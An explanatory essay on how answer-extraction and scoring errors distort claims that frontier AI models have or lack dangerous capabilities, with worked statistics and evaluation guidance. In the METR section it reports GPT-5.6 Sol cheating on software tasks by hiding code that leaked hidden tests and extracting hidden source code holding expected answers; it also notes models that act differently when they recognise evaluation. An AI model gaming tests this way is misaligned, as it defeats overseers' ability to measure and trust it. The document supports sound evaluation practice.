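A benchmark score can support a claim about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold only if the developer states what it will compare the score with. Few developers commit to a number in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by SaferAI, gave eight of 12 companies a score of 10% or less for defining quantitative capability thresholds. Many of the thresholds rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" with no definition of how much uplift is meaningful.

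OpenAI is a partial exception because one of its thresholds for AI self-improvement is numerical, though it isn't a test score. The threshold is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations were above the levels in the draft.

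Amazon's threshold for weapons of mass destruction is also qualitative. A model crosses it by giving expert-level, interactive instruction that enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon, beyond what public tools and research already allow. Krishna and colleagues compare Nova Premier's scores on the biology and chemistry tests with those of Nova Pro, an older Amazon model. They set no pass mark, and the comparison can't show how close either model is to the threshold. The report does describe the test formats, including the four answer options in WMDP and the model grader for BioLP-Bench.

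To judge whether Nova Premier had crossed the threshold, Amazon also relied on Nemesys Insights, an outside firm that had three experts rate each of the model's responses to 120 biology prompts. The model refused or deflected about a third of the prompts, and its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy. Nemesys concluded that the model had shown a capability that was necessary but not sufficient for crossing the threshold, which scores on WMDP or ProtocolQA alone could not have established.

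Meta used a different standard for CWM. It asked whether releasing the model would add to the risks from open models that anyone could already download, and compared it with three of them. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | Answer format | CWM | Range of the other three | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | One of four options | 78.1% | 83.2–86.4% | – |
| WMDP, chemistry | One of four options | 64.6% | 65.9–76.5% | – |
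| VCT, text only | All true statements | 23.8% | 25.7–40.7% | 22.0% |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | All true statements | 31.2% | 33.2–48.1% | 31.0% |
| BioLP-Bench | Open-ended, model grader | 17.7% | 12.5–25.0% | – |
| Cybench | Flag, ten attempts | 25.0% | 17.5–27.5% | – |

Based on results like these, Meta concluded that CWM was within the "moderate" risk level of its framework and released the model. The report describes CWM as performing at or below the level of the other models. But CWM beat at least one of them on BioLP-Bench and on Cybench, so the description is accurate only in comparison with the strongest.

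This kind of comparison is less sensitive to a scoring fault that affects all the models equally. A fault that affects only CWM is more serious, because it would make the new model look safer than it is. To guard against this, Meta allowed every model up to 65,536 tokens per response, which makes a failure like SecEval's unlikely. CWM and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes formatted multiple-choice answers badly, so Meta also used a language model to extract their final answers before scoring. The report doesn't state how many answers this affected or how often the extraction was wrong.

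Meta also tried six system prompts on CWM and found that using no system prompt generally worked best. Scores ranged from 48.6% to 53.1% on ProtocolQA and from 28.9% to 34.0% on the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test. The second range is wider than the 2-point gap between CWM and its nearest competitor on that test, so a different prompt could have reversed their order.

Even when the scores are accurate, the result depends on which models a developer chooses for comparison. SaferAI warns in its assessment that standards could weaken across the industry if companies judge their risks relative to one another. Each release can add a stronger model to the baseline for the next one, and the comparison has no threshold for when the whole group has become too capable.

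## What scoring error does to threshold claims

Whether a scoring error overturns a threshold claim depends on how close the score is to the cut-off and whether the error raised or lowered the score. An error of one point can be enough to overturn a claim, while some claims still hold despite an error of ten points.

### The direction of the error

Let S be the measured score, C the score on a correct reading, e the scoring error and T the cut-off, so that

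C = S − e

If a model's measured score is below the threshold, a rule-out claim (that its correct score is also below the threshold) holds when the harness gave too much credit, because the correct score is then even lower. The claim fails only if the harness missed enough right answers to account for the whole gap between the measured score and the threshold. A rule-in claim (that the correct score reaches the threshold) can be undermined only by undeserved credit.

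| Fault | Effect on the score | Claim it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| The harness misses right answers | Too low | Rule-out |
| The extractor finds the key in a response that settles on another answer | Too high | Rule-in |
| The harness guesses when a response states no answer | Too high | Rule-in |
| The harness drops unreadable responses that are mostly wrong or empty | Too high | Rule-in |
| The harness misreads one model more often than another | The gap between them is wrong | "No more capable than existing models" |

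Because missed answers make a rule-out claim look stronger than it is, a careless extractor can produce a reassuring result without anyone intending it.

A random fallback can instead raise a score above a threshold. Suppose a model answers 580 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly and runs out of tokens on 100 others before naming an option. Its correct score is 58%. If the harness replaces each missing answer with a random letter, the model gains 25 correct answers on average, which raises its expected score to 60.5%, above a cut-off of 60%.

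A model can pass a cut-off without showing any ability, even when the harness reads every response correctly. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes a compressed model, Cloe, whose accuracy on BoolQ and two other tests looked strong because it gave the same label every time. If the right answer to 65% of the questions is "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 65%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes" and on those whose right answer is "no", is 50%.

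The paper therefore counts a capability as demonstrated only if the model passes two tests:

accuracy > max(chance, majority) + 2SE

balanced accuracy > chance + 2SE

Here "majority" is the share of questions with the most common label, and SE is the standard error, which measures the random variation in a score. With 1,000 questions and a majority of 65%, a model must score above about 68% to pass the first test. The rule guards only against wrongly concluding that a model has a capability. A model that fails it may still have the capability, for instance if a badly written prompt made it repeat one label.

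### A score of 55% and a cut-off of 60%

Suppose a developer will treat a model as dangerous if it answers at least 60% of 1,000 questions correctly. The harness scores 550 responses as correct and 350 as incorrect, and finds no answer in the other 100.

| What the harness assumes about the 100 unreadable responses | Score |
|---|---|
| All are wrong | 55.0% |
| They are right as often as the others (the harness drops them) | 61.1% |
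| All are right | 65.0% |

The developer counts them as wrong and reports 55% with a 95% sampling interval:

0.55 ± 1.96 · √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1000) = 0.55 ± 0.031

If 50 or more of the unreadable responses contain the right answer, the model has reached the 60% cut-off, even though the interval of about 52% to 58% appears to rule that out.

The interval doesn't cover this possibility because it reflects only how much the score would vary if the evaluators drew another 1,000 questions from the same source and ran them through the same harness. That harness would probably fail to read about a tenth of the new responses too. In the error formula for extractors, the interval estimates a·r + (1 − a)·f, the accuracy the harness tends to measure, and not a, the share of responses that state the right answer.

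Adding questions makes the report look more precise without making it more informative about whether the model is above 60%. With 100,000 questions and the same rates, the interval shrinks tenfold to 55% plus or minus 0.3 points, but the range allowed by the unreadable responses is still 55% to 65%.

The range of 55% to 65% assumes that the key is correct and that the harness read the other 900 responses correctly. If 20 of the 350 responses marked wrong were right, the upper bound would rise to 67%. If 20 of the 550 credited responses were wrong, the lower bound would fall to 53%. The range also leaves out sampling uncertainty, which would widen it to roughly 52% to 68%. It applies only to the stored responses, since a different prompt or a higher token limit could produce better or worse ones.

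The 61.1% figure leaves out the unreadable responses, and whether it is a better estimate than 55% depends on what those responses contain. If they are refusals or stop before reaching an answer, a correct reading gives 55%, and the rule-out claim is sound as a statement about what the model wrote. If they contain ordinary answers in bold type, the true figure is probably above 60%. The number of unreadable responses is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

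A second evaluator who drops the 100 responses could use the same data to make a rule-in claim. Even if dropping them were justified, the claim would be weak, because the sampling interval around 61.1% for the remaining 900 responses runs from about 58% to 64%, which includes the cut-off.

### Comparisons and trends

Meta and Amazon compared their new models with existing ones instead of using a fixed cut-off. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, explains why this is attractive. A model's absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend on context, but evaluators can still make meaningful comparisons between models.

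The comparison inherits the errors in both scores:

S_new − S_old = (C_new − C_old) + (e_new − e_old)

When two models' scores are compared, equal scoring errors cancel. Running both models through the same harness doesn't guarantee equal errors, because the models may write their answers differently. Suppose an existing model answers 66% of the questions correctly and the harness recognizes 99% of those correct answers. A new model answers 70% correctly, but the harness recognizes only 90% of those. If the harness marks no wrong answers as correct, the existing model scores 65.3% and the new one 63.0%. The developer could report that the new model is no more capable than what is already available, although its true accuracy is 4 percentage points higher.

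Scoring error can affect trends in the same way, because newer models often follow format instructions more closely. This invented series uses a cut-off of 60% and again assumes that no wrong answers are marked correct.

| Model | Responses that state the right answer | Right answers the harness recognizes | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 62% | 85% | 52.7% |
| Second | 63% | 92% | 58.0% |
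| Third | 64% | 99% | 63.4% |

The third model appears to be the first to cross the threshold, but all three were above it. An early-warning system based on these scores would respond two models late. It would also overstate the rate of progress, since the measured score rises by 10.7 points while the true score rises by 2.

A forecast from this series would then err in the opposite direction and be too high. Extending the measured trend puts a fourth model at almost 69%. But the harness already marks 99% of right answers correct, so better formatting can add less than a point. If the model's real ability improves by one point again, it can score no more than 65%.

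Lyu's experiments with models of about 7 billion parameters show that format changes can account for most of a measured gain, though the one pair of larger models showed almost no such effect. Scorers can also have more trouble extracting answers from a new model than from its predecessor. Qwen3.6, for example, scored zero when a stop sequence cut off its output at the first line break. In such cases, a flat trend is falsely reassuring because it can hide real improvement. Even without scoring errors, exact match on long answers can make gradual improvement look like a late, steep rise. An early-warning system that waits for the score to rise may therefore leave little time to respond.

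### How cheating changes the score of GPT-5.6 Sol

A scoring rule can also matter more than all the other uncertainty in an evaluation. METR (2026), an independent AI evaluator, found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks.

METR summarizes a model's performance as a time horizon. People first do the tasks, or experts estimate how long they would take. The model then attempts them, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. In simplified form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is

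p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A few results on the longest tasks can move h a long way, because they determine where the curve falls.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by which METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of agent scaffold.

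| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR's choices for scoring cheating attempts resemble the ways a harness can treat unreadable responses. Dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that contribute most to the estimate, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gave a figure far beyond what METR thinks its tasks can measure.

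The interval for the usual rule ends at 40 hours, well below the estimates from the other two rules. It covers only the uncertainty that remains after METR has chosen how to score cheating, just as the interval in the 55% example covers only what remains once the harness's treatment of unreadable responses is fixed.

The rule also determines how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that an estimate of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas counting the cheating as success raises the estimate more than tenfold. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to the other models, so their cheating would count as success too. That would probably narrow the gap but is unlikely to close it, because the other models cheat less often.

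Cheating has no obvious correct score, unlike a misread answer letter. A model that finds the answer in hidden source code has shown skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure, and the attempt doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure is reasonable for measuring what the model achieved within the rules. But it is the least cautious option for a claim that the model falls below a capability threshold, because it gives the lowest estimate.

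METR considered none of the three figures robust. Instead, it used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. It therefore judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

This is a defensible way to reach a decision, but the other evidence is partly subject to the same scoring problem, because the additional benchmarks have their own harnesses and the developer supplied their results. OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

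In an earlier evaluation, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the scoring rule made much less difference. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR also read many failed runs and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required tools the agent didn't have. Removing those tasks gave an estimate of 3 hours 28 minutes. Both estimates are within the original interval.

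METR calls this review "a highly biased procedure" because it looked only at failures. It could find runs wrongly scored as failures but not runs wrongly scored as successes, so it could only raise the estimate. That bias is cautious for a rule-out claim, but the same review would be a poor check on a rule-in claim.

Removing the seven tasks also raised the time horizon of GPT-5, the older model, by about 28%. The faulty tasks had therefore made both models look weaker without distorting the comparison between them. In such cases a relative claim is safer than an absolute one, but METR had to re-score both models to establish that the comparison held.

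METR also extrapolated the trend six months ahead and arrived at a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes. It considered even 20 hours too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. Raising every estimate in the trend by 28% would bring the projection to about 17 hours. Raising them all by the same proportion as the cheating rule changed this model's estimate would bring it to about 19. Either correction alone leaves the projection below 20 hours, but the two together would take it to more than 24. This calculation is rough because the corrections may overlap and may differ for older models.

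### Stein-Perlman's criticism of company reports

Few company reports allow outsiders to repeat this kind of calculation. Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). His main complaint was that the companies reported results, often strong ones, and then claimed that their models were safe without explaining how the results supported that claim.

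OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of the four biology tests in its report, and OpenAI described the remaining test as close to saturation. OpenAI still placed the model below its high-risk threshold and did not say what results would have changed that decision. DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests but no human scores to compare them with. Anthropic mentioned cut-offs for many tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests the decision depended on.

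Readers can't tell whether a scoring error matters unless the cut-off is stated. An error that lowers a model's score by 5 points changes the result if the cut-off is 3 points above the reported score, but not if it is 30 points above.

Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies underestimated their models through poor elicitation, meaning they failed to get the models' best performance. He mentioned missing tools, models that gave up too early and wrongly formatted answers. Real users can fix these problems, so in his view the scores don't describe the models' actual capabilities.

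His examples involve large differences:

- On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, known informally as Sonnet 3.6, and 0.24 for its successor. METR had previously got 0.51 from the older model.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber evaluations with better elicitation, and the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%.
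- DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. After recalculating the score to allow several attempts, it reported about 0.72.

None of these figures isolates the effect of answer extraction, so they can't show how much harm it does. The RE-Bench and Meta results involved different runs with different elicitation, and Anthropic warned that its RE-Bench scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. The DeepMind example concerns the aggregation rule. A success rate of 15% per attempt becomes 73% if one success in eight independent attempts is enough, so the score can rise that much without any change in the model.

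Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, but objects that Meta's tests could not have established this. A faulty scoring harness can likewise support a true conclusion by accident, and the next model tested with it may be more dangerous.

An earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, similarly criticized Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic's scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an older model differed by only 3 points, but its score for the older model differed from METR's by 30. The result was therefore little evidence of what either model could do at its best.

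The replies under Stein-Perlman's main post were mixed, and no commenter identified themselves as speaking for one of the companies. One commenter, sanxiyn, agreed about the cyber tests and wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown vulnerabilities, which were then being disclosed, but gave no further evidence. Another, Noosphere89, partly defended Anthropic's high cut-offs, arguing that benchmarks don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model can score well and still be much less useful in practice. But Noosphere89 also criticized Anthropic for not explaining its reasoning, and couldn't see why it considered one model potentially dangerous and not the other.

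METR observed in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that agents usually do better on software benchmarks than in messier real situations, which supports part of that defence. This bias makes scores overstate real-world performance, while missed answers lower them, so it helps protect rule-out claims. But there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, because the bias depends on the task and missed answers depend on the harness.

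Stein-Perlman doubted that evaluation results had much influence on companies' decisions. By August 2025, according to his follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had come to accept that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. They now based their case for safety on filters that block harmful answers and security that prevents theft of the model.

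A developer that makes this concession no longer needs a low biology score, so missed answers matter less there. Rule-out claims still matter for its weaker models, for other risks and for higher thresholds. The safeguards also need testing, and scoring errors can distort those tests too. xAI reported that its models answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% when testers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat the model's safety training. If a grader mistakes harmful answers for refusals, such rates will be too low and the safeguards will look better than they are.

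### When scoring error matters less

Companies don't usually rely on one benchmark to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies. According to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a 2025 comparison, Anthropic's policy combined tests with analysis of specific threats, attempts to improve elicitation, and forecasts. DeepMind's used early-warning tests with alert levels, and outside experts who tried to draw out harmful behaviour. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also covers evidence from inside the company, including incidents with its own AI agents and how much AI speeds up its research.

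Human studies can correct a misleading test result. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Non-experts wrote plans for simulated attacks. Some used only public tools, some had access to a model from the start, and others worked without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

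Gupta and colleagues found that the model's help was sometimes rated equivalent to expert instruction, but they confirmed a material advantage over public tools only in the radiological domain. Judging only the quality of the instructions would have led to more warnings than the full study supported, so they separate preliminary screening signals from confirmed findings.

That separation works well for false alarms, because a high screening score leads to a closer look, but it doesn't protect against a low score that ends the assessment. Several kinds of evidence reduce the harm from missed answers only if they are independent and the other studies go ahead regardless of the benchmark result. Five benchmarks that share a faulty extractor can all be wrong in the same direction, and experts who see the five low scores before giving their opinion may be influenced by them.

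Another reason for less concern is that the strongest models mostly follow the requested format. Wang and colleagues could read 99.9% of the answers they collected from commercial chatbots. If u is the share of unreadable responses and the harness reads all the others correctly, then

C ≤ S + u

With u = 0.1%, the unreadable responses can change the score by at most a tenth of a point, which matters only when the score is almost exactly at the cut-off. This objection is largely right for short multiple-choice questions with a good extractor.

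The bound is weaker elsewhere because it ignores answers that the harness extracts but fails to match with the key, and long or structured answers leave more room for such errors. Repairing the format of lists raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on linguistics problems by 14 points. A strong model can also score almost zero because of a technical fault, as GPT-5.4 did when its service rejected every request in SecEval. METR's difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol arose because the model found ways to satisfy the scorer that the task's designers had not allowed, not because it disobeyed a format. This problem may grow as models become more capable.

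Developers can also allow for errors by setting the cut-off below the level they consider dangerous. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend "adequate margins of safety" because risk estimates are uncertain and capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. They favor setting good thresholds, even if imperfect, and erring on the side of safety.

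In the example with 1,000 questions, an alert level of 50% would have triggered further investigation, because the reported score was 55%. To rule out a true score of 60% despite 10% unreadable responses and about 3 points of sampling uncertainty, the developer would need a reported score below roughly 47%. A smaller margin would be enough if the harness could read more of the responses.

A margin helps only if it is larger than the error. A five-point margin would cover most of the differences between extractors on RedSage-Bench, where the median was 1.3 points, but not the largest, which was almost 80. Errors that large often affect only one model, so past experience with other models is a poor guide to the margin needed. A margin wide enough for the worst case would trigger an alert for nearly every model. The direction of the margin also has to suit the claim, because lowering a cut-off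 to make rule-out claims safer makes mistaken rule-in claims more likely.

Following a format is sometimes part of the capability a test is meant to measure. An agent that can't write a valid command can't operate a computer, and a program that calls a model may depend on correct JSON. In those cases, a response in the wrong format is a real failure, and giving it credit would overstate what the system can do without help.

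The argument doesn't apply to a person who asks a model for advice about a laboratory procedure, because that person can read a correct answer whether or not it is in a box. Even for an agent, the failure may depend on one scaffold's notation for commands, and someone who wants to misuse the model can write a more tolerant parser or choose another scaffold. With an open model, they can also train it to use the required format. A format failure is therefore good evidence for a rule-out claim only if the people or systems in the threat scenario couldn't easily fix it.

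## Detecting and reporting scoring error

Evaluators who keep the full text of the responses can find most scoring errors before they publish a score. Only the fifth of these checks requires new model runs.

1. Store every response exactly as the model returned it, with its prompt and settings.
2. Report the extraction rate for each model.
3. Re-score the responses with a second extractor that works differently from the first.
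4. Have people read all the unreadable responses and a random sample of the others.
5. Repeat the test with a few other prompt formats.
6. Recompute the score under each defensible rule and check whether the threshold claim holds under all of them.

### Stored responses and a second extractor

The harness should save each response before it removes any reasoning or converts the text, because no later check can recover what those steps delete. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping full logs of the tested model and any model grader, along with the model version, provider, code version, prompt templates and scoring settings. Benchmark documentation is often less complete. In their cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues could not reproduce 44 of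 72 configuration fields from the documentation.

The log should also record why each response ended, so that evaluators know whether it needs re-generation or only re-scoring.

The Network advises evaluators to start with small exploratory runs of perhaps two to five questions and compare the results with the developer's published scores, since a faulty chat template or a compressed copy of the model can lower performance without any error message. A run this small can reveal a total failure, such as a service that rejects every request, but not a moderate one, because a model that normally gets 85% right will by chance get three or fewer out of five right about one time in six.

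Evaluators have to report the extraction rate separately for each model. If nine models have a rate of 99.5% and a tenth has 60%, the average is still almost 96%. Evaluators should also sort the unreadable responses into refusals, technical errors, responses cut off before an answer, and answers the extractor missed, because only the last group contains scoring errors.

A second extractor is most useful if it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the first. If the first is a regex cascade, the second could be a language model that is given the response but not the answer key. People should then read the responses where the two extractors disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct extraction than disagreement is of an error, because both extractors may misread the same response.

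### How many responses to read

Suppose that the scorer is wrong about a share p of the responses and that people check n of them at random. The probability that they find no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

If the readers find no errors in 100 responses, the error rate is probably below 3%, and if they find none in 300, it is probably below 1%. For n responses, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n if they find one error and about 6.3/n if they find two.

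The sample should come from the responses that could overturn the claim. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model scores below 70% on a test of 800 questions. The harness marks 520 responses right and 248 wrong, and can't parse the other 32, so the score is 65%. People read those 32 and find 12 right answers, which raises the score to 66.5%. For the model to reach 70%, another 28 of the 248 responses marked wrong (11.3%) would have to be right.

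If people then read 60 of those 248 responses and find no scoring errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 5%, or about 12 responses, so the score is unlikely to exceed 68%. A random sample of 60 from all the readable responses would contain only about 19 that the harness had marked wrong. The upper bound for that group would be about 15%, which is too high to support the claim. A developer making a rule-in claim should sample the responses marked right instead.

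The rule assumes that readers notice every error. If they notice only a fraction d of errors, the bound becomes 3/(dn), so readers who catch 80% of errors need a sample a quarter larger for the same bound. Readers are less likely to accept the scorer's mistakes if they write down each response's final answer before seeing the key or the scorer's verdict.

Each model needs its own sample. Checking 300 responses from ten models, 30 from each, gives a 1% bound for the whole collection but only a 10% bound for any one model. Each subject within a benchmark also needs its own sample, because a scorer could misread every answer in a small subject and still have a low overall error rate.

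When the readers do find errors, evaluators can use the sample to correct the score. The Network mentions a method called prediction-powered inference, which combines many automatic verdicts with a smaller number of human ones. In its simplest form, with hᵢ for the human verdict on response i and sᵢ for the automatic one, both either 0 or 1,

corrected score = S + (1/n) · Σᵢ (hᵢ − sᵢ)

where S is the automatic score on all the responses and the sum covers a random sample of n of them. Suppose that in a sample of 200 from an 800-question test, readers change ten verdicts from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. The correction is 8/200, or 4 points, with a 95% margin of about 3 points either way. Unlike the sample of 60 above, this one has to cover all the responses, including those the harness marked right.

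Scoring errors can distort measurements other than accuracy. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of whether AI agents can tell when they are likely to fail. On τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks, agents that solved a task with high confidence looked overconfident when the answer key was wrong. Almost all of them scored better on this measure when the researchers used only tasks with verified grading.

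### One prompt for every model, or the best prompt for each

Giving every model the same prompt makes the test easy to repeat and prevents evaluators from favouring a model by working harder on its prompt. But a prompt that suits one model can cause errors in another, as the placeholder in CyberMetric did.

Choosing the best prompt for each model gives a better estimate of what the model can do, so it is safer when claiming that a model can't do something. It also takes more work, and the comparison between models is fair only if each gets a similar amount of effort. Picking the highest score from many prompts on the same questions also biases the result upward. If ten prompts are equally good and random variation gives each score a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

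The Network therefore recommends choosing prompts on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score, but it notes that the number of questions matters more than the percentages. Meta used 101 text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, so this split would leave only 20 to 30 for the final score. A score of 24% on 25 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points either way. For a test this small, evaluators could instead tune the prompts on similar questions from elsewhere.

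The same precaution makes sense for extractors. Anyone who adds patterns after seeing which responses the first ones missed should test the new version on fresh responses.

The Network advises evaluators to score every model's outputs by the same criteria, whichever approach they take to prompts. Otherwise a difference between two models' results could come entirely from the scoring.

Scoring should hold fixed what counts as a right answer, rather than a particular regex. If one model's best prompt asks for a boxed letter and another's asks for JSON, the extractor must accept either format from any model.

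### Rechecking the threshold claim

A scoring rule is defensible if evaluators can justify it without knowing what score it produces. They should list the rules before calculating scores so that they can't leave out an inconvenient one later. For the 800-question test, the listed rules might produce these results. The last row assumes that the evaluators also ran two other prompts and had people check the responses in the same way.

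| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Count unreadable responses as wrong | 65.0% |
| Drop unreadable responses | 67.7% |
| Use the readers' verdicts on unreadable responses | 66.5% |
| Add the most missed answers consistent with the sample of 60 | About 68% |
| Use the readers' verdicts with the best of three prompts | 71.0% |

The model scores below 70% under the first four rules but not under the last. Better scoring can't remove this difference, because the model gave more right answers to the third prompt. The developer can still report that the model scored below 70% with the original prompt, but shouldn't use that score to rule out the capability. Testing the third prompt on new questions would show whether its advantage was partly luck.

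Even without the third prompt, the result applies only to these 800 questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It explains that the second needs a wider interval because it must account for which questions happened to be in the benchmark. In the example, this adds a margin of about 3 points, so a score as high as 68% would be compatible with more than 70% accuracy on similar questions.

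NIST also estimates the difficulty of each question from the results of 22 models, and suggests that these estimates can reveal problematic questions. A question with a wrong key might appear much harder than expected. This method is less useful for detecting a faulty extractor that affects every question about equally, because the model would just appear less capable.

### What the standards ask for

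McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed a checklist for developers' reports in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. STREAM covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, while the Network's guide covers automated tests of language models in general. The table compares their advice with the checks above.

| Check | The Network's guide | STREAM's checklist |
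|---|---|---|
| Stored responses | Keep full logs and settings | Publish an example question and response |
| Extraction rate | Look for formatting errors and sort failures by type | No separate item |
| Second grader or human check | Compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample; consider several model graders | State whether anyone compared a model grader with people or other graders |
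| Other prompts | Record each version and its effect | Give results under alternative test conditions |
| Threshold claim | Outside its scope | State which results would rule a capability in or out |

Neither document recommends that evaluators publish an extraction rate, although doing so would add only one column to a results table. The Network's guide also doesn't specify how large the human sample should be, but the 3/n rule can help evaluators choose a size.

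The guide's section on debugging recommends reading transcripts, particularly those of failed runs and unusual outputs, to look for misunderstood instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals. It also warns about models that exploit loopholes in the test or behave differently when they recognize that they are being evaluated. Where reading every transcript is impractical, evaluators can search for set phrases or use a language model to scan them, provided they check the scanner against human labels. Reading mainly failed runs has the same one-sided bias as METR's review of its time-horizon tasks. The guide's separate advice to validate scores on a representative sample corrects for this if the sample includes responses marked right.

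NIST has also drafted guidance, AI 800-2, for technical staff who run automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026, described its adoption as voluntary and invited comments until 31 March. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the Network's guide in July, and the guide still links to this draft rather than a final version. In November, NIST issued another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on a type of evaluation that the Network's guide leaves out.

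According to the Princeton researchers, the AI 800-2 draft covers comparability between models, sensitivity analyses, debugging and documenting test settings. The draft warns that a statistical analysis may not account for variation from prompt format. It also suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual questions, and it treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The researchers want it to go further on transcripts, which they consider a prerequisite for evaluating safety and compliance. They also want evaluators to run each task several times and test reworded prompts. In their study of 14 models, agents often handled technical faults well but failed when the same instruction was reworded.

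The similarities between the two sets of guidance are only weak evidence that evaluators reached the same conclusions independently. NIST (2026) noted in February that the Network's preliminary consensus reflected many of NIST's own efforts, including the AI 800-2 draft.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more legal weight. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. As the Network summarizes it, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is correct under the test conditions, so a harness that misses many right answers should fail this requirement. External validity means that the result also applies to real conditions. The three requirements alone don't specify which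 checks a company must run or how much scoring error is acceptable.

### Evidence of compliance

The available evidence on compliance is mostly indirect. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier studies that found that many developers' reports omitted basic details of their methods. They also cite OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA. The change may have made the test more realistic, but outsiders can interpret the score only if OpenAI documents what it changed. SaferAI gave companies low marks for quantitative thresholds, which suggests that many would do badly on the item about results that would rule a capability in or out.

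STREAM includes a rubric for grading reports, which could produce more direct evidence. However, the rubric measures the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation, so a well-documented test with a poor extractor could get a high grade. For example, Meta's report on Code World Model gave the confidence intervals and alternative test conditions included in STREAM's criteria, but no error rate for the model that extracted answers. STREAM's item on model graders doesn't clearly cover models that only extract answers.

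Developers can't always publish the responses that outsiders need to check the scoring, because answers about biological or chemical weapons may be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and including the third party's statement in the public report. The third party would need the raw responses and the scoring code to check for scoring errors, since a table of final scores doesn't show which answers the harness missed.
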